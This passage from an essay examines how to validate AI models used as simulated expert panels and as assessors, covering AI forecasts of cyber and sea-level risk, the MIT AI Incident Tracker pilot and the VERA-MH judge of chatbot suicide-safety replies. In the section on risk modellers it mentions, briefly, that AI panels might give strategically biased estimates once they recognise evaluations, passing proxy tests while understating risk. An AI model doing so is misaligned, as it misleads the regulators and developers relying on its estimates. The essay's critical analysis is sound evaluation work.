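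Averaging the two panels would produce an estimate that neither panel supports. A developer could instead claim that its AI matches experts who think benchmark skills carry over to real attacks, and report how far the AI's estimates are from those of experts who don't. Lorenz and Fritz address the general problem by treating agreement with experts only as supporting evidence. This is reasonable as long as a mismatch lowers confidence in the AI, because otherwise the comparison can only raise it.

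Lorenz and Fritz also used AI panels to repeat a 2019 study in which experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, the AI panels' median estimates were about half the experts' median. The original study may have been in the models' training data, but the size of the difference suggests that they weren't simply repeating it. Measurements may eventually show which estimates were closer, if the climate warms roughly as the question assumes.

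The researchers then gave a GPT-5.1 panel ice measurements from after 2018, which were close to the earlier trend. The panel's medians fell by about 20%, which would move its 2050 estimate further from the original experts' estimate. The researchers say this shows that a panel can take in new evidence, but they don't claim that 20% was the right amount. An evaluator could learn more by also giving the panel irrelevant measurements, which shouldn't change the estimates, and invented ones showing rapid melting, which should raise them.

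### Rewording a question after a mismatch

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study, which Fritz had co-written. One question was about the average ransom across all successful attacks. According to the information sheet, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The answer is therefore $165,000 (30% of $550,000) if the question includes victims who pay nothing, and $550,000 if it covers only those who pay.

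The human experts answered for victims who pay. In each AI panel, four of the five personas started from $165,000. The researchers found this in the models' reasoning, then reworded the question to cover only victims who pay. The table shows the median first-round estimates for the least and most capable AI in the study.

| Panel | Wording | Least capable AI | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Original | $550,000 | $750,000 |
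| GPT-5.1 | Original | $180,000 | $220,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | Reworded | $575,000 | $700,000 |
| Opus 4.1 | Original | $175,000 | $575,000 |
| Opus 4.1 | Reworded | $575,000 | $1,000,000 |

The researchers' explanation is convincing because several personas had worked out the $165,000 figure explicitly, and after the rewording every persona started within 6% of $550,000. The original comparison was between answers to two different questions. Even after the rewording, the Opus 4.1 panel still expected a much larger increase in ransoms from a highly capable AI than the experts did.

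The AI panels may not have misread the question, since "all successful attacks" seems to include those in which nobody pays. If the risk model accounts for the payment rate elsewhere, the experts gave the right figure. Otherwise, their answers overstated the average ransom more than threefold. The mismatch may have exposed a fault in the human study, and finding such faults is a good reason to run an AI panel even if nobody intends to use its estimates.

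However, using the reworded result as evidence that the AI matches experts has the same weakness as tuning a prompt on test cases. The researchers looked for an ambiguity because the answers differed, so they may have missed ambiguities in questions where the answers happened to match. Lorenz and Fritz published the results for both wordings, so readers can see what changed, but the result for the original wording should still count as the main one. In a fairer follow-up, people who haven't seen any answers would check every question for ambiguity, and then new human experts and the AI would both answer the revised questions.

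The personas' written reasons would not have revealed the problem in the Opus 4.1 panel. The arithmetic appeared only in the model's reasoning traces (the working it produces before answering), while its stated reasons mentioned factors such as better identification of valuable data. This weakens written reasoning as supporting evidence. Lorenz and Fritz had another AI model sort 1,862 explanations from people and AI panels by the kinds of argument they used. After accounting for which panel answered which question, the kinds of argument explained only another 1.8% of the variation in how far the estimates rose above the baseline.

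The AI panels' explanations often looked more thorough than the experts'. For example, in about 80% of its explanations, the GPT-5.1 panel mentioned a technical limit on what attackers could do, compared with 25% for the human experts. But panels that made similar arguments could give very different numbers. Starting from a baseline of 10 attacking groups, the GPT-5.1 panel estimated that the most capable AI would raise the number to 27, while the Opus 4.1 panel estimated 175, though both cited limits such as law enforcement and a saturated market. The human experts' median was 30.

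### Why five personas are not five experts

Five personas on one model share everything the model has learned, unlike five human experts, who have had different training and seen different cases. If the model overestimates how often victims pay ransoms, prompting it to answer as a compliance officer won't supply the missing data.

Suppose every estimate has the same error variance and any two errors have a correlation of *c*. Averaging *k* estimates leaves this share of the variance:

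(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) / *k*

If five experts' errors are independent, *c* is 0 and 20% of the variance remains. If the personas' errors have a correlation of 0.8, 84% remains with five personas and 80% with 100. The 0.8 is invented, and human experts' errors are rarely independent either, but adding personas is clearly a poor substitute for adding people.

Lorenz and Fritz found that changing the personas moved estimates by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for changing the underlying model. In one test, they replaced the five security specialists with five copies of one superforecaster persona. The panel's estimates moved by 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Opus 4.1, far less than the 16.6-point difference between the human panels. They concluded at the time that the calibration came mainly from the Delphi structure and not from what each persona was supposed to know. The calibration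 may instead have come mainly from the model, since the proxy tests used no discussion.

A confidence interval calculated from the spread of a panel's five personas shows how much the answer might change with other personas on the same model, but not how far the model's answer may be from the truth. Murray and colleagues warn that the low variation among their simulated experts may reflect a lack of diversity rather than genuine agreement. Using models from several developers would help, though these also learn from much of the same text.

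Discussion can make the problem worse. With the original wording of the ransom question, only one Opus 4.1 persona started from $550,000, the figure the researchers had intended. After the mediator reported that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the rest, this persona cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 without any new evidence about ransoms, explaining that "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others were including the chance of payment in theirs. An evaluator should therefore check whether participants revise their estimates because of arguments or just to match the majority.

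### What risk modellers make of simulated experts

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Some participants were uneasy about simulated experts because the method is new and has little empirical support. But there was also a strong desire to test it, since few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, and their time is expensive. Murray and two others who worked on the cyber risk studies co-wrote the report, so it isn't an entirely outside view.

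The report calls the close match between simulated and human experts in recent studies promising, but says that nobody has yet shown the estimates to be accurate in absolute terms. It adds that human panels disagree so much that the human baseline is uncertain too.

Using AI models to estimate the dangers of similarly built models is also circular, since the models making the estimates may share a blind spot about what such systems can do. According to the report, their estimates could also become strategically biased as models become more capable and better at recognising evaluations. An AI panel could then pass every proxy test, where the answers are known, and still understate the risks that nobody can check. Comparing its estimates with those of human experts and unrelated models would make this easier to notice, but wouldn't rule it out.

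Policymakers may trust a panel of human experts more than a panel of simulated ones, even if the simulated panel forecasts better, because human experts have an institutional standing that an AI lacks. Jackson and colleagues recommend using simulated experts within a structured process and developing hybrid methods with human oversight. Their research priorities include testing simulated experts across different kinds of risk, and they give comparisons between AI models priority over comparisons between prompts.

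They also propose validating parts of a risk model when nobody can validate the whole. In an *uplift study*, researchers randomly give some novices access to an AI and compare how well people with and without it complete a task in a safe setting. If an AI panel and a human panel both predict the result beforehand, researchers can check which was closer. The result is a better proxy than a missing benchmark score because it measures how much an AI's abilities help a person, but the study still leaves out real targets that defend themselves. Murray and colleagues add that such studies are expensive, can be impossible for the most skilled attackers, and cover only AI systems that already exist.

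How much validation an estimate needs depends on its use. Jackson and colleagues give the example of two risk models that disagree about yearly damage but rank the same safeguards in the same order. A company deciding which safeguard to build first could reasonably act on that ranking, although the models may share an error that affects it. A regulator that bans any AI expected to cause more than a fixed amount of damage needs the estimate of damage itself to be about right, and neither agreement with experts nor success on proxies can show that it is.

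## Reading two published validation studies

Anyone who reads a validation study, or a claim that cites one, can check it with nine questions:

1. What is the AI supposed to match, and which version and prompt does the claim cover?
2. Who were the experts, who employed them, and how did the researchers select and train them?
3. How many cases were there, and how closely do they resemble the ones the AI will assess?
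4. What did the experts know about the source of each case and about the AI's answers?
5. Did anyone use the reference labels to write the prompt or choose the model?
6. How wide are the confidence intervals, and what are the results for each category?
7. How many high-risk cases were there, and how many did the AI miss?
8. Did the researchers make the same comparison for the AI as for a single expert?
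9. Does anything besides the experts' opinion show who was right?

Two studies from 2026 include enough detail to answer most of these questions. One is a pilot with ten cases, and the other has 90 cases and public data.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The tracker began as a proof of concept for automatically classifying the reports in a public database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. It now covers 1,600 incidents, and the 2026 World Disasters Report and Time magazine have both used its output.

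The MIT AI Risk Initiative writes on the tracker's public timeline that the AI agrees with expert consensus about as much as two independent experts agree with each other. The published evidence for this is the ten-incident pilot, but the timeline doesn't give the number of incidents. The tracker's main page, *How is AI harming us?*, is more cautious and states that nobody has completed a systematic validation study.

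The timeline also omits the model's name. The tracker used Claude Sonnet 4 at the time of the pilot, but the best results came from Claude Opus 4.6 with a revised prompt. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with an updated model and prompts, so anyone quoting a figure from the tracker should check which version produced it.

The experts were two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research. Their background seems suitable for judging what caused an incident, but one of the five classifications is the incident's risk level under the EU AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable. This is a legal category, and a lawyer might apply it differently. MIT gave the reviewers the same instructions as the AI and told them to use only the incident reports, so people and models worked from the same evidence. The reviewers rated every incident separately before discussing it, and the human baseline correctly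 comes from those first ratings.

The ten incidents included one from each of the tracker's seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. This covers every domain but leaves the rarest risk levels almost untested. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 3% of reported incidents as "unacceptable" and 35% as "high risk". At a 3% rate, a random sample of ten would contain no unacceptable incident about 74% of the time. The 3% comes from the AI's own classifications, so it could be too high or too low.

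The table shows how eight models did with the original prompt, compared with the reviewers' agreement with each other.

| Classification | Ratings per model | Result with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of ten types of harm | 100 | Several models met or exceeded the human baseline of 0.31 |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Four models scored below zero, against a human baseline of 0.56 |
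| Cause (three questions) | 30 | All eight models exceeded the baseline |
| Domain | 10 | Most models were close to the baseline |
| Subdomain | 10 | Models that fell short did so by about one incident |

The 0.31 and 0.56 are quadratic weighted kappas. The 100 severity ratings all come from the same ten incidents, and a reviewer who misunderstands one report may get several of its ratings wrong, so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent ratings would be. The public timeline describes a severity scale with 13 categories of harm, so the pilot can't have covered all of them.

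The two experts' agreement on harm severity was 0.31, which is an easy baseline for a model to reach. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the models that beat it most clearly, but it was also the least consistent, with an average self-consistency of 69% over repeated runs, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6. When experts agree this little, the severity scale is probably the first thing to fix. MIT suggests that incomplete reports and differences in the reviewers' experience contributed to the low agreement.

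The comparison also favours the AI, because it measures the AI's agreement with a consensus but each reviewer's agreement with the other reviewer. The team could correct this without new data by calculating how well each model agrees with each reviewer's first ratings.

Even in a fair comparison, ten incidents are too few to show whether a model does as well as a reviewer. Suppose the model matches the consensus on 8 of 10 incidents and the two reviewers match each other on 7. The 95% intervals are about 49% to 94% for the model and about 40% to 89% for the reviewers, so the model could be much better or much worse than a reviewer.

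The same caution applies to the bad results. Treating weighted kappa as a correlation gives the reviewers' 0.56 on the EU AI Act a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.9. By the same approximation, a model whose true agreement was 0.3 would score below zero about one time in five. Four such scores are less convincing than they look, because all four models were scored against the same ten labels and a couple of unusual labels could have lowered every score.

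To improve the EU AI Act ratings, the team had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where the models disagreed with the reviewers, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. The team tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 met or exceeded the human baseline on all five classifications.

MIT describes refining the prompt until agreement on these ten incidents reached the baseline, so that agreement is weak evidence of how well the prompt works on new incidents. Opus 4.6 may have done best partly because it had written the clarifications itself. Some of the clarifications probably do help, though. The models' errors went in both directions (43% too high and 57% too low), as one would expect if the definitions were unclear.

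The team acknowledges most of these limits. It treats differences of one or two incidents as noise, calls for more incidents and reviewers, and plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents that won't be used to revise future prompts. It also suggests having the AI score how relevant each category is instead of choosing one, which would help with incidents that fit two domains.

The follow-up would need about 200 incidents for a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points, as in the earlier example with a physician. It could include all of the roughly 48 incidents that the AI rates unacceptable, mixed with a random sample of the others.

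### VERA-MH

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) tests how safely chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. One AI model plays the user, the chatbot under test replies, and another AI model, the *judge*, rates the conversation. The judge is the AI assessor here, so evidence that it agrees with clinicians doesn't show that any chatbot is safe.

The judge gives each conversation five ratings, on whether the chatbot noticed a possible risk of suicide, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and stayed within the proper limits of an AI. Each rating is "best practice", "suboptimal", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant".

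The claim changed between the preprint and the journal version. The preprint, *VERA-MH* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), called the clinicians' consensus a gold standard and concluded that the evidence supported the test's clinical validity. The journal version, by Bentley and colleagues, calls the consensus reliable and concludes that the evidence supports reliability. It also describes the results on the simulated users' realism as mixed, whereas the preprint treated them as supporting evidence. The 95% interval for agreement among the clinicians widened from 0.73–0.80 to 0.71–0.82. The journal version calculates this interval by resampling whole conversations, which is appropriate because ratings within a conversation aren't independent.

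A later description of the test, *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), calls it "clinically-validated" and cites the agreement figures from the validation. But that paper describes a newer version, with 100 user profiles instead of ten and a judge that answers up to 35 questions one at a time instead of using the validation's 30-item form. The validation also covered only one of the four chatbots with results in the later paper. Bentley and colleagues say that updated versions need external validation.

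#### Six clinicians from one company

All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH, and all the authors hold equity in the company. Two were psychologists and four were counsellors or family therapists. Six counsellors and therapists had started the training, which included 40 practice conversations with feedback, and the researchers kept the four whose ratings came closest to a psychologist's.

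One psychologist and two of the other clinicians then rated each conversation. All three gave the same answer for 336 of the 450 ratings, and on another 113, two outvoted the third. If each were equally likely to be outvoted, the psychologist would have been outvoted about 38 times, but this happened only 7 times. The consensus label therefore matched the psychologist's in 443 of 450 cases. The AI's alpha was 0.81 with the consensus and 0.80 with the psychologist, but because the two sets of labels are almost identical, the second result adds little support to the first.

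The counts also imply that the counsellors and therapists agreed with the psychologist 86% of the time, but with one another only 76% of the time. The psychologists may have been more consistent, or the other four may have learned to rate as the psychologists did, since they had practised with feedback from an expert and been selected for their agreement. To find out, clinicians from another company who haven't had this preparation could rate the same conversations, which are public, as are the ratings and code.

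The clinicians rated independently and didn't know which chatbot they were rating. One of the clinicians had helped write the user profiles. The researchers excluded that clinician's answers from the analysis of how realistic the users were, but kept them in the safety ratings.

After each batch of 30 conversations, the researchers checked the clinicians' agreement and gave them general feedback. The feedback could have made their ratings more alike, but agreement was 0.81 after the first batch, 0.78 after two and 0.77 after all three. This is some evidence that the feedback didn't raise agreement. However, each batch used a different chatbot, so later conversations might have been harder to rate and the feedback might have compensated for that.

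The clinicians and the judge also used the same form with the same wording. On this form, a single "yes" to a serious fault makes the rating "high potential for harm", however good the rest of the conversation was. The results therefore show that the AI can apply the form much as trained clinicians do, but they don't show that the form captures everything clinicians would consider dangerous. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that one item can reverse a rating and that this may weaken the test's validity.

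#### A good result against single clinicians

The study supports the claim that the AI agrees with a clinician about as often as another clinician does. Adding the AI (GPT-4o, an old model) to the panel only lowered alpha from 0.77 to 0.76, but half of the pairs of raters in that panel are two clinicians. The paper's counts of disagreements allow a more direct comparison. Two clinicians gave the same rating in 1,121 of 1,350 comparisons (83.0%), and the AI and a clinician did so in 1,118 of 1,350 (82.8%).

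The researchers also tested three other judges, which had alphas of 0.77 to 0.82 with the consensus. Each judge's ratings agreed closely across five runs, at 0.92 to 0.98. The results changed little when the researchers gave larger disagreements more weight or removed the ratings that the form fills in automatically when a rater sees no risk. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one model or one choice of coefficient, but they can't address problems that all the analyses share, such as the clinicians' common employer.

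#### The harmful replies that the AI missed

The paper reports 61 underestimates, in which a clinician chose "high potential for harm" and the AI chose "best practice" or "suboptimal". That is 4.5% of all 1,350 comparisons, but this kind of underestimate is possible only when the clinician chose "high potential for harm". The AI underestimated the harm in 19% of those 322 cases.

The true share of misses is higher, because this definition leaves out cases the AI rated "not relevant". The AI gave 98 ratings of "high potential for harm". Comparing each with three clinicians' ratings gives 294 comparisons, and the clinician's rating was milder in 53 of them. That leaves at most 241 in which both ratings were "high potential for harm", so the AI missed at least 81 of the clinicians' 322 such ratings, or 25%.

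The consensus included 106 ratings of "high potential for harm". The judges' sensitivity ranged from 77.4% (82 of 106) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.9% (90 of 106) for GPT-5.2, which Bentley and colleagues call moderate, with room for improvement. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha of the four judges, at 0.82, and GPT-5.2 had one of the lowest, at 0.78. The differences are small, but a developer who chose the judge with the highest alpha would have chosen the one that missed the largest number of "high potential for harm" ratings.

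The misses are also concentrated in one area. This table covers GPT-4o as the judge and combines counts from the journal version with alphas from the preprint.

| What the chatbot should do | Rated "high potential for harm" by clinicians | By the AI | Alpha among clinicians | Alpha between AI and consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice possible risk | 4 of 270 (1%) | 0 of 90 (0%) | 0.55 | 0.83 |
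| Ask about it | 145 of 270 (54%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Guide the user to human help | 134 of 270 (50%) | 50 of 90 (56%) | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Be supportive | 2 of 270 (1%) | 0 of 90 (0%) | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Keep within an AI's limits | 37 of 270 (14%) | 3 of 90 (3%) | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The AI agreed with clinicians least on whether the chatbot kept within an AI's limits, the question on which clinicians agreed with one another most. Most of the gap comes from chatbots diagnosing users with a mental health condition. Clinicians objected to this in 27 of their 270 ratings, equivalent to 9 of 90, while the AI objected once. A developer could probably fix this by clarifying what counts as a diagnosis, but wouldn't learn of the problem from the overall alpha of 0.81.

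Almost half of the clinicians' ratings of "high potential for harm" (144 of 322) were for failing to ask whether the user was suicidal or in danger. The overall sensitivity therefore depends heavily on how well the AI detects this omission. Only ten ratings were for giving information about suicide methods, far too few to show how reliably the AI detects it.

The clinicians' low alphas for noticing risk and being supportive may partly reflect uneven use of the ratings, as in the kappa paradox.

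#### Ninety conversations with ten simulated users

The 90 conversations came from ten user profiles, each used nine times with different combinations of AI models. The confidence intervals treat the conversations as independent, so they don't fully reflect how much the results might change with ten other profiles. No profile described a user under 18.

The researchers told the simulated users how openly to talk about suicide, because hints are harder to detect than plain statements. Clinicians' ratings of openness matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. Chance would produce about 33% with three levels, so the instructions seem to have had little effect. The conversations still varied in openness, and the AI judge agreed with clinicians more closely when users were very open or in imminent danger. If that pattern holds in a larger sample, the AI judge agrees less with clinicians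 about the users whose risk is easiest to overlook.

Clinicians found the users' situations mostly realistic and their writing style somewhat realistic. But these ratings are hard to interpret because, as Belli and colleagues point out, clinicians may be comparing the conversations with talk therapy, while people are usually much more direct with chatbots.

The mix of cases matters less than usual if developers use the judge only on VERA-MH's own simulated conversations, where the designers decide how many users are at risk. But Belli and colleagues say the judge can also rate conversations from a chatbot's real users, most of whom won't be suicidal. In the preprint, the alpha between the judge and the consensus was only 0.33 on the nine conversations whose user had no suicide risk. Nine conversations are too few for a firm conclusion, but the low alpha is a good reason to run a separate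 test before using the judge on real conversations.

A judge used to rank chatbots must also be about equally accurate on each. GPT-4o's alpha with the consensus was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o's conversations, which suggests that these were easier to rate, although a judge might also favour its own model. The researchers recommend pooling several judges. This reduces the effect of any one judge's bias, but wouldn't help if newer chatbots' longer replies are harder for every judge to rate.

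Since the users didn't exist, there are no outcomes to show whether the clinicians or the AI were right, or whether chatbots with better ratings keep people safer.

### What each study supports

| Question | MIT tracker pilot | VERA-MH validation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | AI agrees with a consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other | AI judge agrees strongly with a reliable clinical consensus |
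| Experts | Two reviewers with AI research backgrounds | Six trained clinicians employed by the developer, three per conversation |
| Cases | Ten real incidents, chosen to cover seven domains | 90 simulated conversations from ten user profiles |
| Blinding | Reviewers rated separately, using only the reports | Clinicians rated separately, without knowing which chatbot it was |
| Independence of labels | Prompt revised on the test incidents | AI and clinicians shared a form, and clinicians had feedback between batches |
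| Statistic | Exact matches and weighted kappa, mostly on ten ratings | Alpha with confidence intervals, plus results for each type of rating |
| High-risk cases | Probably very few at the "unacceptable" level | 106 by consensus, of which the AI judges missed 16 to 24 |
| Human benchmark | Two reviewers with each other, an easier test for the AI | AI and single clinicians compared on the same conversations |
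| Outcome | None | None |

A fair restatement of the tracker's claim would be:

On ten incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with two reviewers' joint labels for severity, cause and domain at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. It also did so for subdomain and EU AI Act risk level after a prompt revision based on the same incidents. These results justify a larger test on new incidents. Until that test is done, the tracker's trends are only indicative.

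The claim for VERA-MH can be stronger:

GPT-4o rated 90 simulated conversations with ten adult user profiles, using the version of the VERA-MH form tested in the study. It agreed with trained Spring Health clinicians about as often as the clinicians agreed with one another. Four AI judges missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus placed at high potential for harm, and GPT-4o rarely flagged it when a chatbot diagnosed a user. A judge with this record is good enough for finding faults in a chatbot during development, provided clinicians check a sample of the conversations it rates as safe.
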